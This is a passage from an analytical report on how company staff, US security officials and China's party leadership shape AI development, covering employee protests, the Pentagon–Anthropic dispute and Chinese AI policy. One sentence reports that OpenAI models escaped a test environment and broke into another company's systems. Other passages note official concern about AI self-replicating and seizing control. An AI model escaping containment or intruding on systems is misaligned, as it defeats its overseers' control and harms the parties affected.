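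People tend to join companies that share their beliefs and leave when they no longer agree, which reinforces each company's culture. Dario Amodei and several colleagues, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. This sorting can make each company more uniform, with fewer people inside to point out its mistakes.

Researchers' values also affect their work, though not always as they intend. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. Christiano hoped it would help keep advanced AI safe. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text-prediction program into ChatGPT, an assistant whose success intensified the AI race that many safety researchers feared.

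Christiano went on to lead AI safety work at a US government institute in 2024. People also move from government to AI companies. The *Pacing the Frontier* signers include Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI and now consults for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and is now at OpenAI. Officials who expect to work for an AI company may be reluctant to anger it, whatever its values are.

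### Can employees overrule executives?

Project Maven is the classic case of employees changing a company's decision. Google had a contract to help the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google completed the contract but did not renew it, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies.

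Employees had even more power at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

A law firm later reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI's summary, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. It is still often described as a defeat for effective altruism, because two of those directors had links to the movement. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis shows that staff can defeat a board when nearly all of them agree, another employer will hire them, and they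 stand to benefit financially. Employees who protest against a profitable contract lack at least the financial incentive.

Google employees pressed the company again in April 2026, when more than 600 of them, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking it not to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Google signed the Pentagon deal the same day. The deal allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" and commits Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder.

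Employees told Fortune that layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Google also had much more to lose by refusing the deal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals, and after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. With fewer signers and more at stake for Google, the second protest would probably have failed even if engineers had been as hard to replace as before.

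Protests at OpenAI were no more successful. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had urged their companies to set the same limits as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and its head of robotics resigned.

Some DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union. They want the right to refuse work on moral grounds, and they want Google to restore the pledge on weapons it dropped in 2025. Two unions asked a government body in November to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By December 1, organizers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Organizing would be harder in the United States, where many engineers depend on their employer for a visa. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and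 colleagues, 2025) also describes growing retaliation there and a culture that encourages engineers to see success as a personal achievement.

*Pacing the Frontier* had more signers than the Google letter but is a poor test of employee power. Amodei signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also does not ask any company to slow down.

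### Does competition wear commitments away?

*Pacing the Frontier* blames competition for companies' unwillingness to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would each get a benefit of 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A rule that bound both would solve the problem, which is why the signers want governments to be able to impose one. But if executives expect to win the race, or think the danger is small, they may prefer racing even when a rival would agree to slow down, in which case competition would be more of an excuse than a cause.

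Competition has weakened some commitments. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" when it dropped its pledge on weapons, according to The Next Web. OpenAI paused some training in July 2026 after its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. On August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Competition can also turn concern about safety into a reason to go faster. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes this can join the race without giving up any principle. If several companies believe it about one another, their concern for safety will not slow any of them down.

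Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that a commitment can survive heavy pressure. But the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors, so the refusal affected which company's AI the military used more than whether it used AI.

Employees may later find it harder to defend such commitments. Their power depends on being difficult to replace, and by June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. A company whose AI does most of its research would be much less vulnerable to a threat of mass resignation like the one that brought Altman back.

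## What worldview would national security officials bring to a government-controlled AI project?

National security officials would probably treat an AI project as a contest with China, and would want secrecy and a large American lead. They often disagree about when to use force, but most are much too sure of their own judgments. Public opinion influences their visible decisions about war, but would probably matter less in a secret program.

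If the government took control of advanced AI, national security officials would make decisions that company executives and staff make now, including what to train and what values a model should have.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitization means treating an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The process has three steps:

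1. Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something people value is in mortal danger.
2. An audience whose support the leader needs accepts the claim.
3. The leader sets aside rules that would normally apply, for example by spending money in secret or restricting trade.

Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only an attempt. In 2002 President George W. Bush argued that Iraq's weapons programs were an urgent threat. Congress accepted his argument and authorized war. Most members of the UN Security Council did not accept it, but the United States invaded anyway, so Congress was the audience that mattered.

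Real threats can also go through this process. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred ordinary politics because emergencies cut debate short. Critics such as Didier Bigo replied that security agencies often gain power through routine work, like building databases, without a dramatic announcement. On that view, a standard software contract could matter as much as a presidential speech.

### Proposals for a state-led project

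Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a national security issue in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, with superintelligence following soon after. He also thought that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, and that Chinese spies could easily steal models from American companies. He predicted that the government would start its own project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would become something like defense contractors.

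Aschenbrenner held no office, but the idea gained official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Others with security experience objected, including Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it.

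American leaders have so far accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but not his proposal for a government-led AI project. In his November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, President Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI for scientific research, mainly through the Energy Department's laboratories. Companies still own and train the leading models. Security officials have gained influence in other ways. Intelligence chiefs now decide which models qualify for voluntary government testing, and they lead the Super Intelligence Force.

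### What security professionals are said to assume

Scholars and critics often attribute five assumptions to people who work in national security.

| Assumption | Possible effect on an AI project |
|---|---|
| Rivalry: other great powers are competitors first | China's progress sets the pace |
| Relative gains: it matters who gains more | Officials reject a deal that helps both countries if it helps China more |
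| Worst-case planning: prepare for what an enemy could do | Officials assume China has a secret project until someone disproves it |
| Secrecy: openness helps the enemy | Few people know what the project is building |
| Primacy: the country is safest when it is clearly the strongest | Officials keep racing even with a comfortable lead |

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) described professional officers as expecting conflict and judging enemies by their capabilities instead of their intentions. Patrick Porter argued in 2018 that the American foreign policy establishment was so used to primacy that it rarely considered alternatives.

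Official statements about technology fit this description. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". A few weeks later the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But someone concerned only with relative gains would not have let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed, as Trump agreed to do in December 2025 in return for a share of the revenue.

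Nobody seems to have surveyed the officials most likely to run an AI project on all five assumptions. Existing surveys suggest a more cooperative outlook than the table does. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has repeatedly found that foreign policy leaders support an active American role in the world more than the public does, which is compatible with primacy. These leaders have also favored trade more than the public has, which is harder to reconcile with a fixation on relative gains.

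Officials also distinguish between types of foreign government. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* reports identical experiments on members of the public and State Department employees. The employees were more opposed than the public to military action against other democracies, and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. People with these views might readily share an AI project with Britain or Japan, but the result gives little reason to expect them to share it with China.

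### Soldiers, diplomats, analysts and appointees

Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi's *Choosing Your Battles* (2004) found that military officers were less willing to use force for goals such as protecting human rights than civilian elites who had never served. Once a war had begun, however, the officers wanted fewer limits on how to fight it. Officers with similar views might resist adopting an unreliable AI model, but object just as strongly to a company's restrictions on a model they already relied on.

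Intelligence agencies disagree with one another. In 2002 most of them concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for conventional rockets. They were right, but the government did not act on their assessment. An AI project with a single chain of command and few outsiders might not produce such dissent at all.

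Political appointees owe their jobs to the president and usually leave with him, so their outlook can change much faster than that of career staff. They can also overrule career staff. A study of colonels or analysts may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI project would do under a particular defense secretary.

### How overconfident are they?

National security officials in different jobs and countries are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) studied 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were attending four institutions, including the US National War College. More than 90% of most classes took part. The officials made 63,130 judgments about how likely statements were to be true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined."

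When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored accuracy by squaring the gap between each estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57% of the time, the average is about 0.35. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge.

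The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever claim they were asked about. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110%. If a president asks whether China is hiding a powerful model, this bias would make officials too ready to say yes. Asking them to weigh several explanations for the same evidence should help.

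These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. People also tend to look more overconfident when questions are hard. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them underconfident, so careful procedures may correct overconfidence. A two-minute explanation of the bias improved officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than answering 50% every time.

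A group of 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and were about as overconfident as the security officials. But the public doesn't decide whether to start a race or call one off, and Friedman's results give little reason to think that the people who do would judge the risks better.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a company rejects the government's view of security. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called unprecedented. Congress wrote these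 laws mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems.

In securitization theory's terms, Hegseth declared an American company, Anthropic, to be the threat, and judges became the audience, but they have not agreed. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one supply chain risk designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

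In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

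The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander needs to know a system will work in the middle of an operation. But the court's majority accepted a fear of what Anthropic might do, without requiring proof that it would. If courts defer to worst-case planning like this, officials can punish a supplier for a danger that never appears. Anthropic argued that the ruling would put other companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

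The dispute is better evidence about Hegseth and Trump than about security officials in general. The two men led the campaign in public, and it is unclear how many career officers agreed with them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Its approved mission includes building unmanned systems cheaply and quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy spends more to destroy a drone than the drone is worth. The team creating the command aims to have it operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Each military service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational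 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The command is much narrower than a project to build advanced AI, but it is an early test of who can constrain such a project. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs congressional authorization. Under its November 30 memo, the team has until the end of December to confer with Congress about the powers it wants. According to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass a law.

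This may be ordinary contingency planning. It could also allow Hegseth to create much of the command without new legislation, just as Democrats take control of both houses. Congress would still control the budget, and the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

### Does public opinion still constrain them?

Experiments suggest that politicians respond to public opinion about military force. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented current and former members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis. Ten armed terrorists had crossed from Lebanon through a tunnel, some had escaped back, and the security establishment was divided over whether to attack their bases. The researchers randomly assigned members to read that more than 75% of voters either wanted or opposed an attack.

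Current and former Knesset members were more willing to attack when the public supported it. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 87 of the 288 people contacted responded. About three quarters of the 87 were no longer in the Knesset, but many had relevant experience, and 43% had been ministers or deputy ministers.

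Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found a similar response in *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022). Members of the British Parliament who received information about public opinion on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea moved their own preferences closer to the public's. Because the policy was real, the result does not depend on an invented crisis.

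Unlike legislators, most security officials do not need votes. The participants in *Atomic Responsiveness* are closer to the people who might run an AI project, because they include American and British government employees in policy roles as well as British parliamentarians. Strong public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, but it had less effect on their views about retaliating for a nuclear attack.

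Public opinion can encourage force as well as restrain it, and leaders may even be more aggressive than voters want. Friedman (2022), in *How Leaders Use Foreign Policy Positions to Shape their Personal Images*, argues that presidents and candidates take hawkish positions to look strong, because voters value strength in a leader even when they dislike the policy. A president could likewise promise to beat China to superintelligence even if most voters preferred caution.

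These experiments gave participants clear information about what the public wanted. In a classified AI project, the public would have no opinion on decisions it had never heard of, so officials would have to guess what it would want, and foreign policy elites are bad at this. The Israeli scenario also described a divided security establishment, which left room for public opinion to decide the matter. Public opinion might matter less if the experts all agreed.

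### Would security control make AI more accountable?

Aschenbrenner argued that a government project would be safer than private companies because it would have a chain of command, vetted staff and much better protection against spies. Officials also have legal duties that executives lack. Congress can summon them and cut their budgets, inspectors general can investigate them, and voters can replace the president who appointed them. Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's designation in court, but the public had no comparable way to challenge Google's decision to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Soldiers and civil servants also don't stand to make billions of dollars from releasing a model early.

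Security control would also reduce the number of people with a say. Employees with security clearances could not publish open letters about classified work and could go to prison for leaking it. Rival companies, which now adopt different limits and criticize one another, might become contractors for a single customer. Officials who spend their careers on foreign threats would decide questions that have little to do with such threats, such as how a model should discuss religion or whether it should help people organize a protest.

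The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows how formal accountability can fail under secrecy. A secret court approved the program in 2006, and congressional committees knew about it, but most Americans didn't learn of it until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Public opinion changed the policy, but only after someone broke the law to inform the public. A similar delay could do much more harm if officials had meanwhile given a powerful AI values that were hard to change.

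Some of this secrecy is avoidable. A government project would have good reason to hide its model weights and the details of its weapons, but much less reason to hide the principles it trained its models to follow. If Congress required the project to publish those principles, voters could object to them without learning anything that would help China copy the model.

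## What does the Chinese Communist Party leadership want from AI, and who can constrain it?

China's leaders want AI to make the country richer, stronger and less dependent on foreign technology without weakening the Communist Party's hold on power. Companies, scientists and other officials influence how the leaders pursue these aims, but nobody in China has a reliable way to overrule Xi Jinping. Ordinary people sometimes win concessions, mostly from local officials over everyday problems.

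Chinese leaders are therefore more insulated from the public than American security officials are. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not expect a judge to strike down the government's orders against it.

### How the party makes decisions

Every five years a congress elects the party's Central Committee, which had 205 full members in 2022. The Central Committee then chooses the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee and the general secretary. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* puts the Politburo at 24 members and the Standing Committee at seven. In practice the top leaders settle the lists of names in advance, so they mostly control the bodies that formally elect them.

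Xi has been general secretary since 2012. He also chairs the Central Military Commission and is China's president. The legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018.

Party commissions direct the ministries. The party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, and IGCC's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission* reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, not Xi, chairs it. Ding is the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. Xi chairs the commission for internet policy, whose office, the Cyberspace Administration, censors online content and regulates chatbots. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the state planning agency to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but it is unclear how well this works. A company may be able to play a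 censor off against an economic planner, as long as the top leaders have not taken a side.

Private companies build most of China's leading models, and the party has several ways to control them. Any company with three or more party members is supposed to have a party branch. In 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Regulators can also intervene without owning a stake. In November 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them.

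But the leaders need these companies. Xi invited Ma and the founder of the AI company DeepSeek to a meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. In the current five-year plan, the government promises businesses a larger role in national decisions about science and technology, and leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach. This gives companies influence over how China develops AI, but they cannot veto the leaders' decisions.

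Senior officials are less able to restrain Xi than they used to be. Only 162 full members attended the Central Committee's meeting in October 2026, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) attributes the thinning of the top ranks to Xi's purges, though some members may have been absent for other reasons. By early 2026, investigators had targeted five of the six generals who joined Xi on the military commission in 2022. Purges on this scale may also make officials reluctant to report bad news, such as a dangerous flaw in a model the leadership is proud of.

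### What the leaders profess

EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a good guide to official doctrine. The plan's first core principle is the party's leadership over every area and stage of economic and social development.

The plan also commits the country to Marxism-Leninism. In Marx's theory of history, changes in the "productive forces", such as labor and technology, eventually force changes in who owns things and how people work together, which in turn reshape politics and culture. The planners use this vocabulary when they call for adapting "the superstructure to the economic base". Someone who accepts the theory has an extra reason to care about AI, because a country that leads a technological revolution also gets ahead in history. Lenin added that a disciplined party should lead the way.

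The party's other major aim is national rejuvenation, which means restoring the wealth and standing that China lost to foreign powers from the Opium Wars onward. Xi told the Politburo in January 2026 to approach "future industries" with this aim in mind, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

Finally, the leaders pursue security alongside development. Like American security officials, they plan for the worst case, but their idea of security includes protecting the party's rule. The October communiqué credits the party with finding two ways to avoid the decline that ended earlier dynasties: the people's oversight of government and the party's "self-reform". The party controls the main channels for both, so neither lets anyone outside the party remove its leaders.

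### Do they believe it?

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that ideology guides Xi. He says Xi has moved politics toward Leninism, economic policy toward Marxism and foreign policy toward nationalism. Part of his evidence is timing. In 2017 the party revised its official diagnosis of Chinese society's main problem, giving more weight to unbalanced development, and campaigns against inequality and powerful technology companies followed about three years later.

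Other scholars give doctrine a smaller role. Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry attribute the party's resilience to its habit of trying policies out and dropping those that fail. In *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued that China's leaders mainly want to protect their own rule, not to spread their system abroad.

These readings often predict the same behavior, since a Leninist and a cynical autocrat would both censor a chatbot. Their predictions should differ when following doctrine would hurt the leadership's other interests. The table gives two cases in which AI could help distinguish them.

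| What guides the leaders | If controls slow AI development | If AI replaces many workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Keep the controls that doctrine requires | Bring AI companies under public ownership |
| Pragmatism | Relax them | Test various remedies and keep what works |
| Regime survival | Relax only those that don't protect the party | Pay or police the people most likely to protest |

The evidence so far on what the leadership wants is mixed. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After Chinese companies and scholars objected, the final rules required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models not offered to the public, but kept the political restrictions. This best fits the view that the leadership's main aim is to keep the regime in power, although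 a committed Leninist might have made the same choice. The prominent role for private companies in the five-year plan is harder to reconcile with a strict Marxist reading of the leadership's aims.

Document No. 9, an internal party directive from 2013, warned officials about constitutional democracy, civil society and independent journalism in much the same terms as public propaganda. This suggests the ideology is not only for show, since leaders would otherwise have had little reason to repeat it in secret. But officials trying to protect their power would also worry about the same things the directive warned about.

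Doctrine can also outlast the policies behind it. The five-year plan endorses both Mao Zedong Thought and Deng Xiaoping Theory, although Deng dismantled much of Mao's economic system. The leaders will probably insist on party control of AI, and their documents are a good guide to that. The documents are therefore a weaker guide to who will own the technology or how fast the leaders will develop it.

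### From doctrine to AI policy

In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official summary of Xi Jinping's remarks. Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI and to master high-end chips and basic software, a goal that American export restrictions had made urgent. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies.

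In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner noted that Xi's message had changed little despite progress in AI. The summary did not mention large language models, let alone AGI or superintelligence. Xi then seemed to see AI mainly as an industrial technology that China had to master, rather than as a possible successor to human decision-makers.

The rules on chatbots build the party's values into models more directly. A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should check that a model's output reflects "core socialist values". They must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also prepare at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model therefore can't pass by avoiding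 politics, and has to discuss approved subjects in an acceptable way. This is the clearest case among the AI decisions covered so far of a political elite writing its own values into AI.

In the five-year plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, the government promises to spread AI through industry, education, health care and public administration. It mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" only briefly, in a passage on algorithms. Observers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while Arcesati's *China’s next five-year bet on AI* describes an "all-in embrace". Both can be right, because the planners seem much more interested in using AI everywhere than in being first to build a superintelligence.

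Abroad, Xi presents China as the champion of countries that can't build leading models themselves. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he announced that a World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded there and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi, 2026).

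Three months later, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing national security. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defense. It would restrict exports of models that have certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Technology already public through open-source releases or published papers would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

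AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model overseas but not selling foreigners online access to it. Chinese companies could therefore keep foreign customers while the technology stayed in China. This suggests that the leaders put keeping a technological advantage ahead of openness when the two conflict, but try to limit the lost business.

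### Do they worry about losing control of AI?

Some official bodies have taken catastrophic risk seriously for years. In September 2024 a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published a safety framework that listed the possibility that AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't safely accelerate without reliable brakes.

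Several prominent Chinese scientists go further. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. It warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI. That year, Yao and other Chinese experts also signed a statement in Beijing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao has access to senior officials, but that does not mean they act on his advice.

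Xi used the phrase "loss of control" in his July 2026 speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known use of the phrase about AI. She is unsure whether he meant that an AI might pursue its own goals. Chinese officials also use "controllable" to describe technology that is secure from hackers, made in China or politically obedient. In the same forum, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu suggests that Beijing treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as they caught up. But she notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

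The commerce ministry said one reason for the export controls was to keep AI "under human control". This is weak evidence of concern about runaway AI, because a dangerous model could escape control inside China as easily as abroad. Mandatory tests for self-replication or deception that could block a release would be stronger evidence. So would results from the AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026.

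A leader who worries about an AI disobeying humans may conclude that fewer people should be in charge of it, so fear of losing control would not necessarily lead the party to share power over AI.

### What the Chinese public wants

*China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, analyzes a large online survey. As with ordinary Americans, people's views on one issue only weakly predicted their views on others, but there was still a pattern. People who preferred authoritarian rule were more likely to be nationalists and to support traditional values and state intervention in the economy. People who preferred democracy were more likely to favor markets, and were more common among the wealthier and better educated and in more developed provinces. Participants chose to take the survey, so they don't represent the whole country.

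These results give some reason to doubt that a freer China would have a more cautious AI policy. The citizens most opposed to one-party rule also tend to favor markets, and might want less regulation of AI companies. The public as a whole seems enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population, and censorship may have limited how much criticism of AI respondents had heard. Still, there is little sign that the party is ignoring a cautious majority.

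### When officials respond

Chinese officials respond to some public demands. Jidong Chen, Pan and Xu tested this by posting requests on the websites of 2,103 county governments. Each request was written as if from a person in financial difficulty asking how to get assistance. About a third of the counties replied to the basic version. When the writer added that people might protest together, or threatened to complain to higher officials, the reply rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Saying that the writer was a loyal party member made no clear difference.

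County officials apparently feared unrest and their own superiors. Neither fear constrains the Politburo much on a question such as how to train a model, because it has no superiors for citizens to complain to and a training decision gives people nothing visible to protest about. Layoffs caused by AI would be different because they would anger many people in the same place at once.

Censorship makes such protests harder to organize. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could delete them, and checked which ones disappeared. Censors often left harsh criticism of officials alone but removed posts about events that could bring crowds together, even posts that supported the government. The researchers later confirmed the pattern by writing their own posts on 100 sites. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky objected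 that much of the criticism censors tolerated concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. On either account, the leaders can learn what annoys people without letting them organize. Censorship has tightened since the researchers collected these data in the early 2010s.

Large protests still happen, and the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy is the best recent test of whether they can constrain the leadership. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in a building in Ürümqi, crowds in several cities demanded an end to lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. The government dropped most restrictions within two weeks. But it had begun to loosen them before the protests, the virus was already spreading out of control, and the economy was suffering, so the protests probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction.

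### Does nationalism push the leaders?

Popular nationalism could limit Party leaders even where liberal opinion can't, because the leaders claim to defend the nation. A leader who agreed to slow AI development alongside the United States might look weak.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Weiss argued that the Chinese government manages nationalist anger but does not fully control it. The government allowed protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane. Allowing a protest can strengthen China's position in negotiations, because stopping it later would hurt the government politically and foreign governments know this. But this works only if the public's anger could cause trouble.

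Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found in a survey experiment that Chinese leaders could reduce public disapproval of backing down in a territorial dispute, for example by citing the economic cost of war or China's identity as a peaceful nation. If this applies to AI, Xi could probably defend an agreement with Washington, especially one that treated the two countries as equals. Nationalism would constrain him more after a visible humiliation, such as American sabotage of a Chinese data center, and much less in negotiations that the public knew little about.

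### What could change after Xi

Xi is 73 and will probably win another five-year term at the party congress in autumn 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum* (2026). Analysts have speculated that he might also take the title of party chairman, which Mao held. If he serves the full term, he will be 79 when it ends, and many of the most important decisions about advanced AI may have been made by then. He has no obvious heir, so his death or sudden illness could start a power struggle.

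A power struggle among party leaders could either restrain Chinese AI policy or make it more dangerous. Rivals might agree to share power, as party leaders did after Mao, and would then have to persuade one another before taking large risks. They might also compete to look toughest on the United States. Whoever controlled the security services would have an advantage, and AI that could monitor the other contenders would increase that advantage.

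Less than a month after Mao died in 1976, other leaders arrested his closest radical allies, and within a few years Deng was opening the economy to markets. Xi's successor could change direction just as sharply, but by then AI systems trained to Xi's standards may be used to teach children and advise officials throughout the country. The new leader would have to retrain those systems as well as replace people, which would be easy only if the leader controlled the companies and ministries that run them.

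## How have small groups of leaders decided in nuclear crises?

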